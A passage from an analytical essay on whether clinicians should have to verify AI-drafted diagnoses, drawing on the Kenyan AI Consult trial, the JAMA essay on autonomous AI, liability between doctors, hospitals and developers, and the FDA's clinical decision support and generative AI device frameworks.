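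Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested an almost identical tool in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the estimated failure rate was slightly lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Expert reviewers nevertheless judged that officers with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans.

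The trial also provides rare evidence of how clinicians in real care respond to a model's warnings. An expert panel examined 1,000 outputs with red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel considered their decision justified in only 28%.

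So the officers, who made the final decisions, seem to have rejected much sound advice. The panel may not have known some of their reasons, such as a drug being out of stock or too expensive for the patient. The trial also can't show whether patients would have done better if the officers had followed the advice more closely, because nobody assigned them to do so.

### The argument for removing the reviewer

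On 14 August 2026, *JAMA*, a leading American medical journal, published an essay arguing that human correction will soon make some medical care worse. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, claim that language models already match or outperform licensed physicians at five tasks:

- getting relevant information from the patient
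- forming a differential diagnosis
- choosing diagnostic tests
- prescribing treatment in line with guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

They argue that where AI consistently does better than people, it also does better alone than with a person correcting it. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work, perhaps much of it, by 2030.

The essay draws on studies published since January 2024. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists several of them. In 159 simulated consultations, physician raters preferred Google's AMIE to primary care physicians. For example, they rated its history-taking favourably 85% of the time, compared with 50% for the physicians. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. The essay also uses MAI-DxO's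 results on the journal cases.

The claim about correction relies mainly on the 2024 meta-analysis in the table above, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the relevant figures. Combining people with AI produced better results than people alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = +0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Those experiments mostly involved older systems that sort cases into categories, however, and their results varied enormously.

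Emanuel and his co-authors offer two explanations. The first is *algorithm aversion*, people's tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. About 75% of studies on the subject find it, and it is strongest in experts. The Kenyan officers' response to red alerts fits this explanation. The second is deskilling. The evidence for it from colonoscopy is mixed, as an earlier section described.

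Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the essay sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to the GPT-4 trial that the essay cites as support. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, and acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations.

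The main gap in the argument is that a reviewer can be worse than the model overall and still improve its answers. Suppose the model is wrong in 10% of cases and the physician alone would be wrong in 25%. If the physician changes a draft only when a bedside finding contradicts it, they might correct 30% of the model's errors and wrongly override 1% of its correct answers. Errors would then fall from 100 to 79 per 1,000 cases. The benefit depends on whether the reviewer knows when to intervene. The meta-analysis suggests that people often don't, but it can't establish this for every kind of check.

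### The replies, and the step from written cases to patients

The American Medical Association rejected the essay's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, doubted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, which he called "an art". The association's new framework lists human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology among physicians' lasting duties.

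This reply is about what medicine includes, and it largely doesn't answer the essay's claim about errors. A patient may value a doctor's presence and still be safer if the doctor doesn't change the model's diagnosis. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI recommendations. The survey shows strong support among physicians, but it isn't evidence that their authority reduces errors.

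Sumant Ranji makes a stronger objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. Most of the cited studies measure steps in care, such as whether a diagnosis was right, and improving such steps has often failed to improve patients' health. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, where the diagnoses and plans got better but treatment failed about as often.

The trial supports this general warning, but it tested clinicians using AI, so it can't show how AI alone would have performed. The objection also applies to the draft rule, because none of the trials above compares how real patients fare when a model acts alone with how they fare when a physician reviews the same model's work.

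Moving from written cases to patients could change every term in the formula. A model may make more errors when it has to get the history from a frightened or confused person, an exchange of information that epocrates calls a known failure point. Reviewers would then have more to correct. They could also catch a larger share of the errors because they can examine the patient, which is the strongest reason for having a human check. Written tests leave this out, since the physician reads the same text as the model and can't discover a weak pulse that nobody recorded.

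But outside a trial, reviewers are busier and usually see fewer errors, which makes them less vigilant, as an earlier section described. A remote reviewer who only reads the record has the same disadvantages and also can't examine the patient. Results from written cases are therefore a reasonable guide to how well desk review works, but a poor guide to how well a clinician does after going back to see the patient.

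### The burden of review and the cost of waiting

Results differ on whether working with a model takes more time. Consultations in the Spanish simulation were 10.7% longer when the doctors could see the suggestions. In the Kenyan trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool. RheumNow reports a trial in which physicians diagnosed written rheumatology cases in an average of 94 seconds with Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared, and 206 seconds without it. They were equally accurate either way. Wang and colleagues combined three studies and found no overall difference in time.

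These averages don't measure how long it takes to verify a draft, because a physician can finish quickly by relying on the model instead of checking its work. Suppose a real check takes five minutes and the reviewer is the one from the first table. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, checking 1,000 drafts removes a net 47 errors and takes about 1.8 hours per error removed. If the model is wrong in 4% of cases, checking removes a net 7 errors and takes about 12 hours for each. The clinician might prevent more harm by spending those hours with other patients.

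When Penda first tested AI Consult, the tool showed red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians could not realistically fill in during a short visit. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians may begin to ignore alerts when the threshold is too low, so Penda raised it. In an earlier version, clinicians had to ask for feedback, and did so in only about 60% of visits. A hospital therefore has to balance how many errors it flags against how much attention clinicians will give each flag.

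The trade-off is also different where physicians are scarce. Agweyu and colleagues put sub-Saharan Africa at about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. If a rule requires a physician to approve every diagnosis there, many patients will wait for a diagnosis or never get one.

Suppose 1,000 patients need a diagnosis, the model is wrong in 10% of cases, and physicians have time to review 300 drafts. With mandatory review, about 284 patients get a correct diagnosis, 16 get a wrong one and 700 get none. Without it, 900 get a correct diagnosis and 100 get a wrong one. Dropping the requirement therefore gives 616 more patients a correct diagnosis and 84 more a wrong one. This does more good than harm unless, compared with having no diagnosis, a wrong one hurts a patient more than seven times as much as a correct one helps. That may be true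 when anticoagulants are given for undiagnosed chest pain, but it is much less likely for a urinary infection.

The example leaves out other ways to provide care, such as a clinical officer with a model that checks the record. It also assumes that patients who are diagnosed correctly can get treatment. The quality of care matters as well as access to it, because about 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system, according to research that Agweyu and colleagues cite.

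Waiting can be dangerous even in a well-staffed hospital. If the model correctly suspects an aortic dissection and the scan has to wait an hour for a physician's approval, one or two in every 100 patients may die in that hour, at the mortality rate given in the first section. A scan carries some risk, but far less than giving an anticoagulant to a patient with a torn aorta. The hospital could therefore let the model's request for an urgent scan take effect at once and still require a physician to examine the patient before anyone gives an anticoagulant.

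## Who answers for a diagnosis that a clinician has approved

The fifth premise of the case for the draft rule is that a person must answer for the diagnosis. This premise doesn't depend on how often models or reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a hospital has shown that its model misdiagnoses chest pain less often than its doctors. The model then mistakes an aortic dissection for an embolism, and the patient dies. The family could accept the statistics and still want someone to explain what happened and to face the consequences if anyone was careless.

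### What a patient can ask of a person

The argument has four steps:

1. A patient deserves someone who can explain a high-stakes diagnosis, answer questions about it and face consequences for carelessness.
2. A language model cannot do all of this.
3. A clinician can, after checking the diagnosis and adopting it.
4. So a clinician must verify every high-stakes diagnosis before it takes effect.

A language model can't be held accountable for a diagnosis, because it can't lose a licence or pay compensation. It can explain a diagnosis and answer questions about the explanation, but the explanation may not match the calculation that produced the diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* reports focus groups in which some participants thought AI might outperform human judgement in specific situations. The groups still wanted AI to remain a support tool, partly because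 clinicians remain accountable even when their judgement is unreliable. The KevinMD opinion piece *Why accountability in medicine must guide health care AI* (2026) proposes blocking any AI recommendation that can't be traced to the patient's own account. This would make a diagnosis easier to explain, but it wouldn't give the patient anyone to hold accountable.

The first step leaves open who must answer for a diagnosis. When a laboratory machine misreads a blood sample, the laboratory answers for the error, even though no individual reasoned their way to the wrong number. A hospital could answer for a model in a similar way, by explaining how it tested the system, investigating the error and compensating the patient. But it couldn't offer the family someone who had thought about that patient before the diagnosis took effect. That probably matters more to a patient facing surgery than to one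 with a urinary infection.

The third step depends on the doctor having actually checked the diagnosis. A doctor who examined the patient with chest pain can tell the family which findings suggested an embolism and why a scan of the aorta seemed unnecessary, while one who only signed the draft can only repeat its justification, which the family could read themselves. Castro (2026), in *AI in clinical documentation*, imagines a senior hospital doctor who looks over a note written mostly by an AI assistant, agrees with most of it and clicks "sign". Castro asks who is responsible for the reasoning if the patient gets worse that night.

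Responsibility for an approved diagnosis should depend on what the clinician could have done. The clinician in the earlier example reviews 40 drafts a day. At five minutes each, the checks take three hours and 20 minutes. If the hospital allows only half an hour, the clinician has 45 seconds per draft. It is unfair to blame people for not doing what they had no chance to do. The clinician could have refused to sign and so is not blameless, but the hospital made the failure likely by setting that schedule.

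The law sometimes makes people pay for harm that was not their fault, often to guarantee compensation or to put pressure on whoever can best prevent the harm. This doesn't justify making the hurried reviewer pay, because the reviewer can't retrain the model or hire more staff, while the developer and the hospital can.

### The thyroid nodule

In *Clinician in the loop*, published in the *BMJ* in May 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that the usual safeguard, having a clinician check the AI's output, moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds a lump that looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the tool's output, the patient may have unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. If the doctor overrides it, they have to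 reassure the patient and document why they are not doing a biopsy. If they override it and the tool was right, the delay harms the patient and the doctor may be liable.

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues accept that AI needs oversight but doubt that this review provides it, because they think it assumes that clinicians already short of time can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex systems they can't see inside. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop*, an article from a consultancy, similarly accuses manufacturers of now using the clinician as a "crutch" to move risk out of their products.

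Doctors can resolve a disagreement with a colleague more easily than one with the tool. If a radiologist had called the lump suspicious, the endocrinologist could have phoned to ask why, and the radiologist would have been answerable for that reading. With the tool, the endocrinologist has to settle the disagreement alone.

The example shows that review can place an unfair burden on doctors, but review can still help patients. A doctor who correctly overrides a false alarm spares the patient a biopsy. But if Toro-Tobon and colleagues are right that nobody can rely on doctors to do this, developers should have to show that their products are acceptably safe even when reviewers miss many of the errors.

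### Following a wrong answer and overriding a right one

Malpractice law varies between countries, but courts commonly ask whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have, and whether a failure to do so caused the harm. A wrong diagnosis is not negligent in itself. Under this test, a doctor who reviews a model's draft can be liable in two of four situations.

| | The draft is right | The draft is wrong |
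|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows it | Little exposure | Exposed if a careful doctor would have caught the error |
| Doctor replaces it | Exposed if the change was careless | Little exposure if the new diagnosis is right |

Suppose a patient's notes record a weak pulse in one arm, the model's draft diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, and the doctor adopts it. The family's lawyer can argue that the evidence against the draft was in the file and that the doctor's job was to look for it. The doctor can't easily blame the model, since the point of the review was to catch its mistakes. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* notes that responsibility may fall on the physician as the final decision maker. It adds that hospitals may share liability if they use untested tools, train staff poorly or fail to organise proper oversight, and that developers may be liable for a flawed system.

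Professional guidance can increase a doctor's legal risk. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing legal claims, has a framework that emphasises clinician supervision, validation and sign-off of AI outputs. A court could treat such advice as evidence of what a careful doctor does, even if few doctors have time to follow it.

Suppose a doctor wrongly changes a draft diagnosis of aortic dissection to pulmonary embolism. The saved draft proves that the doctor had seen the right diagnosis, whereas the same mistake made without a model might leave no sign that anyone had considered it. As models improve, they will be right in a larger share of their disagreements with doctors, so overriding them will become legally riskier. A doctor who mainly wanted to avoid being sued might then stop overriding drafts, even when bedside findings contradicted them.

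American doctors were already worried about bearing liability alone in 2024. That year, a federal rule on discrimination in healthcare came out in the same month as guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards. Law360 quotes Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, as saying that if an algorithm leads to discrimination against a patient, "you, solely the clinician, are liable now". He was describing discrimination under the federal rule, so his remark does not settle who is liable for a misdiagnosis.

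### Providers and developers each point to the other

In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI. They argued mainly that the companies are best equipped to evaluate the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They were responding to an FDA discussion paper, which drew more than 500 comments according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

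Developers know what data they used to train a model, which cases it failed in testing and when they changed it. A hospital that rents the model may not even know that its version has changed. But a developer can't see whether a particular hospital gives its reviewers five minutes or 45 seconds, or whether staff have started using a tool meant for clinic patients on emergency ones. It would be unfair to make the developer answer for those decisions.

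The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a business federation whose members include device makers, model developers and healthcare systems. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it instead asks the FDA to judge a product's risk by the whole path from its output to a clinical action, including "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer". It also argues that the FDA should not presume a tool is riskier just because patients use it directly.

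This has some logic, since a draft that a doctor will check carefully is less dangerous than an order that takes effect at once. But it could also lead to the shift that Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe. If the presence of a reviewer lowers a product's official risk, the developer may need less evidence to sell it, while the hospital pays for the reviewer, who takes the blame. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce does refer to "meaningful" oversight, so it isn't asking for credit for every signature. It would be reasonable to give a developer credit for human review only if a trial with planted errors had shown that reviewers with a realistic workload catch enough of them.

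The two sides had a similar dispute in an earlier FDA consultation about monitoring AI devices once they are in use. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals and medical groups said monitoring was needed but was the manufacturers' job. A manufacturers' lobbying group replied that "locked" models, which don't change on their own, may not need it. Manufacturers also urged the FDA to rely on its existing quality rules instead of creating a new oversight system, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The argument about locked models is weak, because a locked model's error rate can still rise when the patients or the style of their notes change.

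Each side would save money if the other did the work. It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to who controls each cause of error.

### When oversight becomes a symbol

*Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises and quotes a broader criticism that Abulibdeh and colleagues made in a *Lancet* viewpoint of June 2026. They argue that time pressure, automation bias and the way institutions work often reduce human oversight to a quick approval, making it "symbolic rather than substantive". They add that AI can spread existing inequalities on a very large scale, and that a single reviewer presumed to be neutral may miss harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once.

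Even with more time, a doctor reviewing individual cases may not notice that a model makes more errors in some groups of patients than in others. Suppose a model misses 5% of dissections in men and 15% in women. A doctor who sees one dissection every few years could check every draft perfectly and never learn of the difference. Only someone who compares results across many patients can find it, so a hospital or developer can't meet its duty to look for such differences by adding a reviewer to each case.

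Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three changes:

- *Co-reasoning* would treat the AI as one voice in a clinical discussion.
- *Community-owned governance* would give affected communities the authority to suspend a harmful system.
- *Institutional liability* would move responsibility from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

Co-reasoning could help with difficult cases, but discussing a diagnosis takes longer than signing it, and lack of time is one of the problems co-reasoning is supposed to solve. A community body could stop a system that keeps harming one group of patients, but only after some had been harmed. Institutional liability addresses the time pressure most directly. A hospital that had to pay for errors its reviewers had no time to catch would have a reason to give them more time or to stop using the model for that task.

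Institutional liability also has drawbacks. Doctors who know that the hospital will pay may check less carefully, so they should still answer for ignoring evidence they had time to consider. Hospitals in poor countries may be unable to pay. Pakenham-Walsh quotes a warning from Abulibdeh and colleagues that where doctors have huge patient loads, oversight that relies on someone always being available is unrealistic and may increase risk.

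According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price wants regulators and hospitals to start by giving clinicians clear, limited roles in oversight, with training and continued monitoring. In the long term, he wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as an independent tool that can work without constant supervision. For a clinic with no spare doctor, such a tool would be safer than one that depends on a review the clinic can't provide.

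### Does responsibility make doctors more careful?

People might defend holding the clinician responsible, even when it seems unfair, by arguing that someone who expects blame will check more carefully. Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026) tested a version of this claim in a randomised trial with four groups of Chinese physicians. One group had full responsibility for the diagnosis, and another shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third had "dynamic" responsibility, in which the software reminded physicians that they were accountable when they disagreed with the AI. The control group received no instructions about responsibility.

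Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, five easy and five difficult. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. They could revise their answer if the two diagnoses differed; otherwise they went on to the next case. The analysis covers 96 physicians, 24 in each group.

| Responsibility | Final diagnosis correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
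|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility, the arrangement closest to the draft rule, made almost no difference to accuracy. The 95% interval runs from 9 points worse than the control group to 10 points better, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. Dynamic responsibility raised accuracy by 12.5 points (95% interval 4.3 to 20.7), or a little more than one extra correct diagnosis per physician. Sharing responsibility equally seemed to lower accuracy, but that difference could be due to chance.

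The gap between confidence and accuracy was much larger in the equal group than in the control group, a statistically significant difference. If the gap reflects overconfidence, physicians in the equal group were about 88% confident on average and right half the time. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility with the AI led these physicians to make less effort, but the trial didn't measure how responsible anyone felt.

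The dynamic group's low score of 0.040 is less impressive than it looks. Liu and Wu define the gap as the difference between confidence and correctness, with a correct answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If they measured it case by case, physicians who were wrong 28% of the time could score that well only if they had almost no confidence in their wrong answers. Liu and Wu therefore probably compared average confidence with average accuracy, which has the weakness described earlier for a model's calibration.

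The reason the dynamic group did better is also unclear. Both the dynamic and equal groups changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did, yet the dynamic group had the highest accuracy and the equal group the lowest. Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right on these cases, so we can't tell whether the dynamic group caught more of its errors or accepted more of its good advice. They credit the timing of the reminders, but the other two experimental groups also saw prompts about their responsibility before giving a final answer, so the wording may have mattered as much.

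Another reason for caution is that the physicians knew which arrangement they had, and none of them risked a lawsuit or a patient's life. Liu and Wu filed their plan on a public site before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. The journal made an exception to its rules because it considered the risk of bias low, but advised readers to assess the claims carefully. Liu and Wu also warn that doctors might come to ignore the reminders. Like any check triggered by disagreement, the reminders can't catch a mistake that the doctor and the AI both make.

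### What makes it fair to hold the reviewer responsible

A hospital can fairly hold a clinician responsible for a missed error only if the clinician had a realistic chance of catching it. Duke Health's *Comment* describes four conditions for meaningful oversight, proposed by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. To review a diagnosis, a clinician mainly needs time, evidence and the power to refuse it.

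The clinician's schedule has to include time for checking drafts. A hospital can measure how long a proper check takes for each kind of case and limit the number of drafts per shift accordingly. If it needs more drafts approved than the limit allows, it should hire more reviewers or decide openly which drafts can go without review.

*Access to evidence* means that the reviewer has the original notes and test results, not just a well-written summary, and for chest pain a way to examine the patient or have someone nearby do it. The reviewer also needs to know how the model performs. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, argues that having the final say is not enough if the clinician can't see how uncertain the model is, how it performs in different groups of patients or why it made a recommendation.

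*The power to refuse* means a clinician can withhold approval, order another test or make a different diagnosis without being penalised for slowing the work down. Someone must also be able to stop the system when an error keeps recurring. According to *The EU AI Act*, a guide to the law for healthcare facilities, staff who oversee a high-risk system must have the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off.

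These conditions also help to divide the blame. If the reviewer of the chest-pain draft had ten minutes and access to the notes recording the weak pulse, but signed without opening them, the reviewer should answer for the missed dissection. If the hospital allowed only 45 seconds for the review, the hospital should bear most of the responsibility. If the developer released an update that missed more dissections and told nobody, the developer should bear much of the responsibility, however carefully the reviewer read the draft.

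## Where regulators draw the line between advice and decision

American law also considers whether clinicians have the time and evidence to check a diagnosis, but it does so to decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the diagnostic software at all.

### The American test

In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Software escapes that definition only if it meets all four criteria set out in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the law:

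- *Input.* It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- *Content.* It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
- *Recommendation.* It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- *Independent review.* It lets that professional review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not "rely primarily" on them when deciding about a patient.

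The independent-review criterion treats the software's output as a draft. If a clinician can check the reasoning and makes the decision, the law relies on the clinician's judgement instead of the regulator's, and the developer doesn't have to prove to the FDA that the software is accurate. Software that fails any of the criteria is a device, and companies often need the FDA's permission before they can sell it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised devices that use AI. Most reached the market after their makers showed that they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale.

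The legal test is whether a clinician *can* review the advice, which is a weaker condition than verification. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating the software's purpose and the information it needs, describing in plain language how they built and tested it, and showing the clinician when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. Some developers may have to test whether clinicians can use this information, but the guidance doesn't call for measuring how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch. A system could therefore meet the condition by showing its sources and still mislead the person reviewing them, as CORA's citations sometimes seemed to do.

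It is also unclear whether a language model can satisfy the criterion. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases. The FDA classes it as a device, partly because the clinician can't find out which variables influenced the recommendation. A language model's explanation of its answer may not reveal what influenced the answer either. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not explained how products such as medical chatbots for clinicians could meet the criterion.

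### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation was a device, so developers had a reason to offer a list even when only one option made sense. The FDA still holds that a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" fails the recommendation criterion. But it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

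Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes this change as allowing software that gives a single recommendation to count as a non-device. Under the FDA's stricter wording, such software still fails the test for non-device status, but the agency is choosing not to act and could reverse that choice without a new law. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the change "a bit confusing".

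The old rule may have encouraged a worse design, since the radiologists in an experiment described earlier seemed more easily misled by a list than by a single diagnosis. The new rule has a different weakness. One of the FDA's examples is software that offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but Covington points out that the guidance doesn't explain how developers should judge when one recommendation is clinically appropriate. If that decision is left to the software, a model that settles on an embolism too early will also leave out the alternatives.

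The other change concerns software for time-critical decisions. The FDA used to treat it as failing the recommendation criterion, but now treats it as failing the independent-review criterion, because a clinician "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to examine the basis of the advice. The result is the same, but the new reason fits the evidence on reviewers better. The guidance doesn't define "time-critical", but its examples suggest where the boundary lies. The FDA's leniency can apply to software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke, but not to software that predicts one within the next 24 hours.

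The FDA justifies this rule by citing automation bias, which it says gets worse in urgent situations. Cooley objects that the agency supports the claim with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. The citation is thin, but trials with planted errors have since shown that wrong advice from a language model misleads trained physicians. The trials did not compare urgent decisions with unhurried ones, so the claim that urgency makes the bias worse still rests mainly on research outside medicine.

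### The chest-pain draft under the test

Suppose a company sells a language model to emergency departments, and it drafts "pulmonary embolism, start anticoagulation" for the patient with the torn aorta.

| Criterion | Does the software meet it? |
|---|---|
| Input | Yes. It reads a written summary and one D-dimer result, not a scan or a heart tracing |
| Content | Yes. Symptoms and test results are medical information |
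| Recommendation | No. It gives one diagnosis and an instruction to treat |
| Independent review | No. The decision is time-critical |

The FDA's leniency towards single recommendations would not help the company, because nobody has ruled out a dissection and an embolism is therefore not the only reasonable diagnosis. Even if it were, the software would still not qualify because the decision is urgent. The closest example in the guidance is software that analyzes ECG reports and blood-test results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack, which the FDA lists as a device.

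The test gives a sensible result here because it takes account of time, but it is much less sensitive to how badly an error could hurt someone. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer can escape regulation if it shows the oncologist the studies behind the ranking. The oncologist has days to check, but a poor choice could still shorten the patient's life. Yet software that analyses a medical image is a device even if an error would do little harm. As a safeguard, Congress allowed the health secretary to bring exempt software back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

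The criteria also depend on what the developer intends the software to do. A junior doctor can paste the same notes into a general-purpose chatbot whose developer never offered it for emergency diagnosis. The patient faces the same danger, but the FDA may never have examined the chatbot. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises companies to consider a product's realistic outputs and uses as well as its stated purpose, so a disclaimer may not exempt a product from FDA oversight.

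### A grid of independence and harm

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use language models and other generative AI. Under the approach it describes, the severity of an error would be central to how the agency judges these devices. The FDA states on the paper's web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to carry out the ideas in it.

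The paper places each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, names its four levels:

1. It gives information without directing anyone to act.
2. It directs someone to take an action.
3. It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts with full autonomy.

The other axis measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The FDA would expect more evidence as a function moves up either axis.

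*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes some of the FDA paper's examples. Software that only provides information is low-risk when it advises putting hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash, but high-risk when it advises whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain. Among systems that act by themselves, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The chest-pain draft would rank high, even though a doctor has to approve it, because it directs the doctor towards an action that could kill the patient.

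The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. According to Hall Render, an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words like "recommend", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not offset this. A conversation can also start with general information and drift towards instructions. The agency asks whether a tool is riskier when its user is a generalist rather than a specialist. This is worth asking because the studies of radiologists and blood specialists described earlier found that wrong advice did more damage to less experienced readers.

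The grid tracks risk better than the 2016 test because it separates two things that the test combines. But it still rates a function as safer when a person supervises it. The reason, Lenz explains, is that as a device becomes more autonomous, oversight decreases and wrong outputs become more likely to cause harm. Yet the earlier break-even calculation showed that a reviewer can add errors to the output of a very accurate model. Supervising such a model would lower its official risk but increase the number of wrong diagnoses.

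Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't explain which functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the agency's three existing risk classes. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and its key guidance documents came years later.

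### Examining a device like a doctor

Nobody can test every question that a clinician might type into a language model. Doctors likewise qualify without facing every disease they will later treat. The FDA therefore suggests examining a device's competence on a sample of tasks and then confirming it in realistic conditions. The examination would cover the finished product as hospitals would use it, not the underlying model alone.

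Innolitics lists ten areas that the examination could cover, in four groups:

- *Safety.* Does the device recognise emergencies, stay within its purpose, and express uncertainty where the evidence is contested? Sending too many people to hospital counts as a failure, as does sending too few.
- *Clinical skill.* Does it know current guidelines, ask useful follow-up questions, avoid settling on a diagnosis too early, calculate doses correctly and communicate clearly?
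- *Generalisability.* Does it perform consistently over repeated runs, paraphrased questions, reordered information and long conversations, and across different groups of patients?
- *Agency.* If it can carry out tasks with several steps, does it notice when a tool has failed, and stop for a human decision before doing something irreversible?

Repeated runs and paraphrases would test repeatability and reproducibility, and could have exposed the models described earlier whose triage decisions changed with the patient's tone. The tests of clinical skill would be needed to catch errors that a device makes every time.

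Developers would choose their methods and pass marks in advance. Graders, whether experts or language models, would be independent of the company selling the device and the company that built its model. The FDA recognises that public test questions may have leaked into a model's training data. Lenz objects that the paper doesn't discuss how a developer should set the device's requirements, which would determine the pass marks. Without those requirements, a developer could run every recommended test and still set the pass marks too low.

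After these tests, the developer would confirm the results in one or more of five ways, listed from least to most rigorous. The more rigorous methods also expose patients to the device more.

| Method | What happens |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device answers questions from real patients' past data |
| Shadow deployment | It runs in a working clinic, but its output does not affect care |
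| Standardised patients | It deals with trained actors |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its output on real cases |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow its use in care, sometimes in a randomised trial |

Shadow deployment is especially useful for the draft rule because it can measure a model's error rate on a hospital's own patients, with their untidy notes and missing results, before anyone relies on the model's answers. It can't show what clinicians do when they see a wrong answer, because nobody sees the answers while treating the patient. A prospective study could show this, but the FDA says it might not require one in every case.

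When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". These standards could differ greatly. Clinicians often miss aortic dissections, for example, so a device could match typical practice and still miss many of them. Digital Health Insights adds that it is unclear how an "average clinician" standard would fit with legal liability or reassure patients.

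### Certainty before sale or monitoring afterwards

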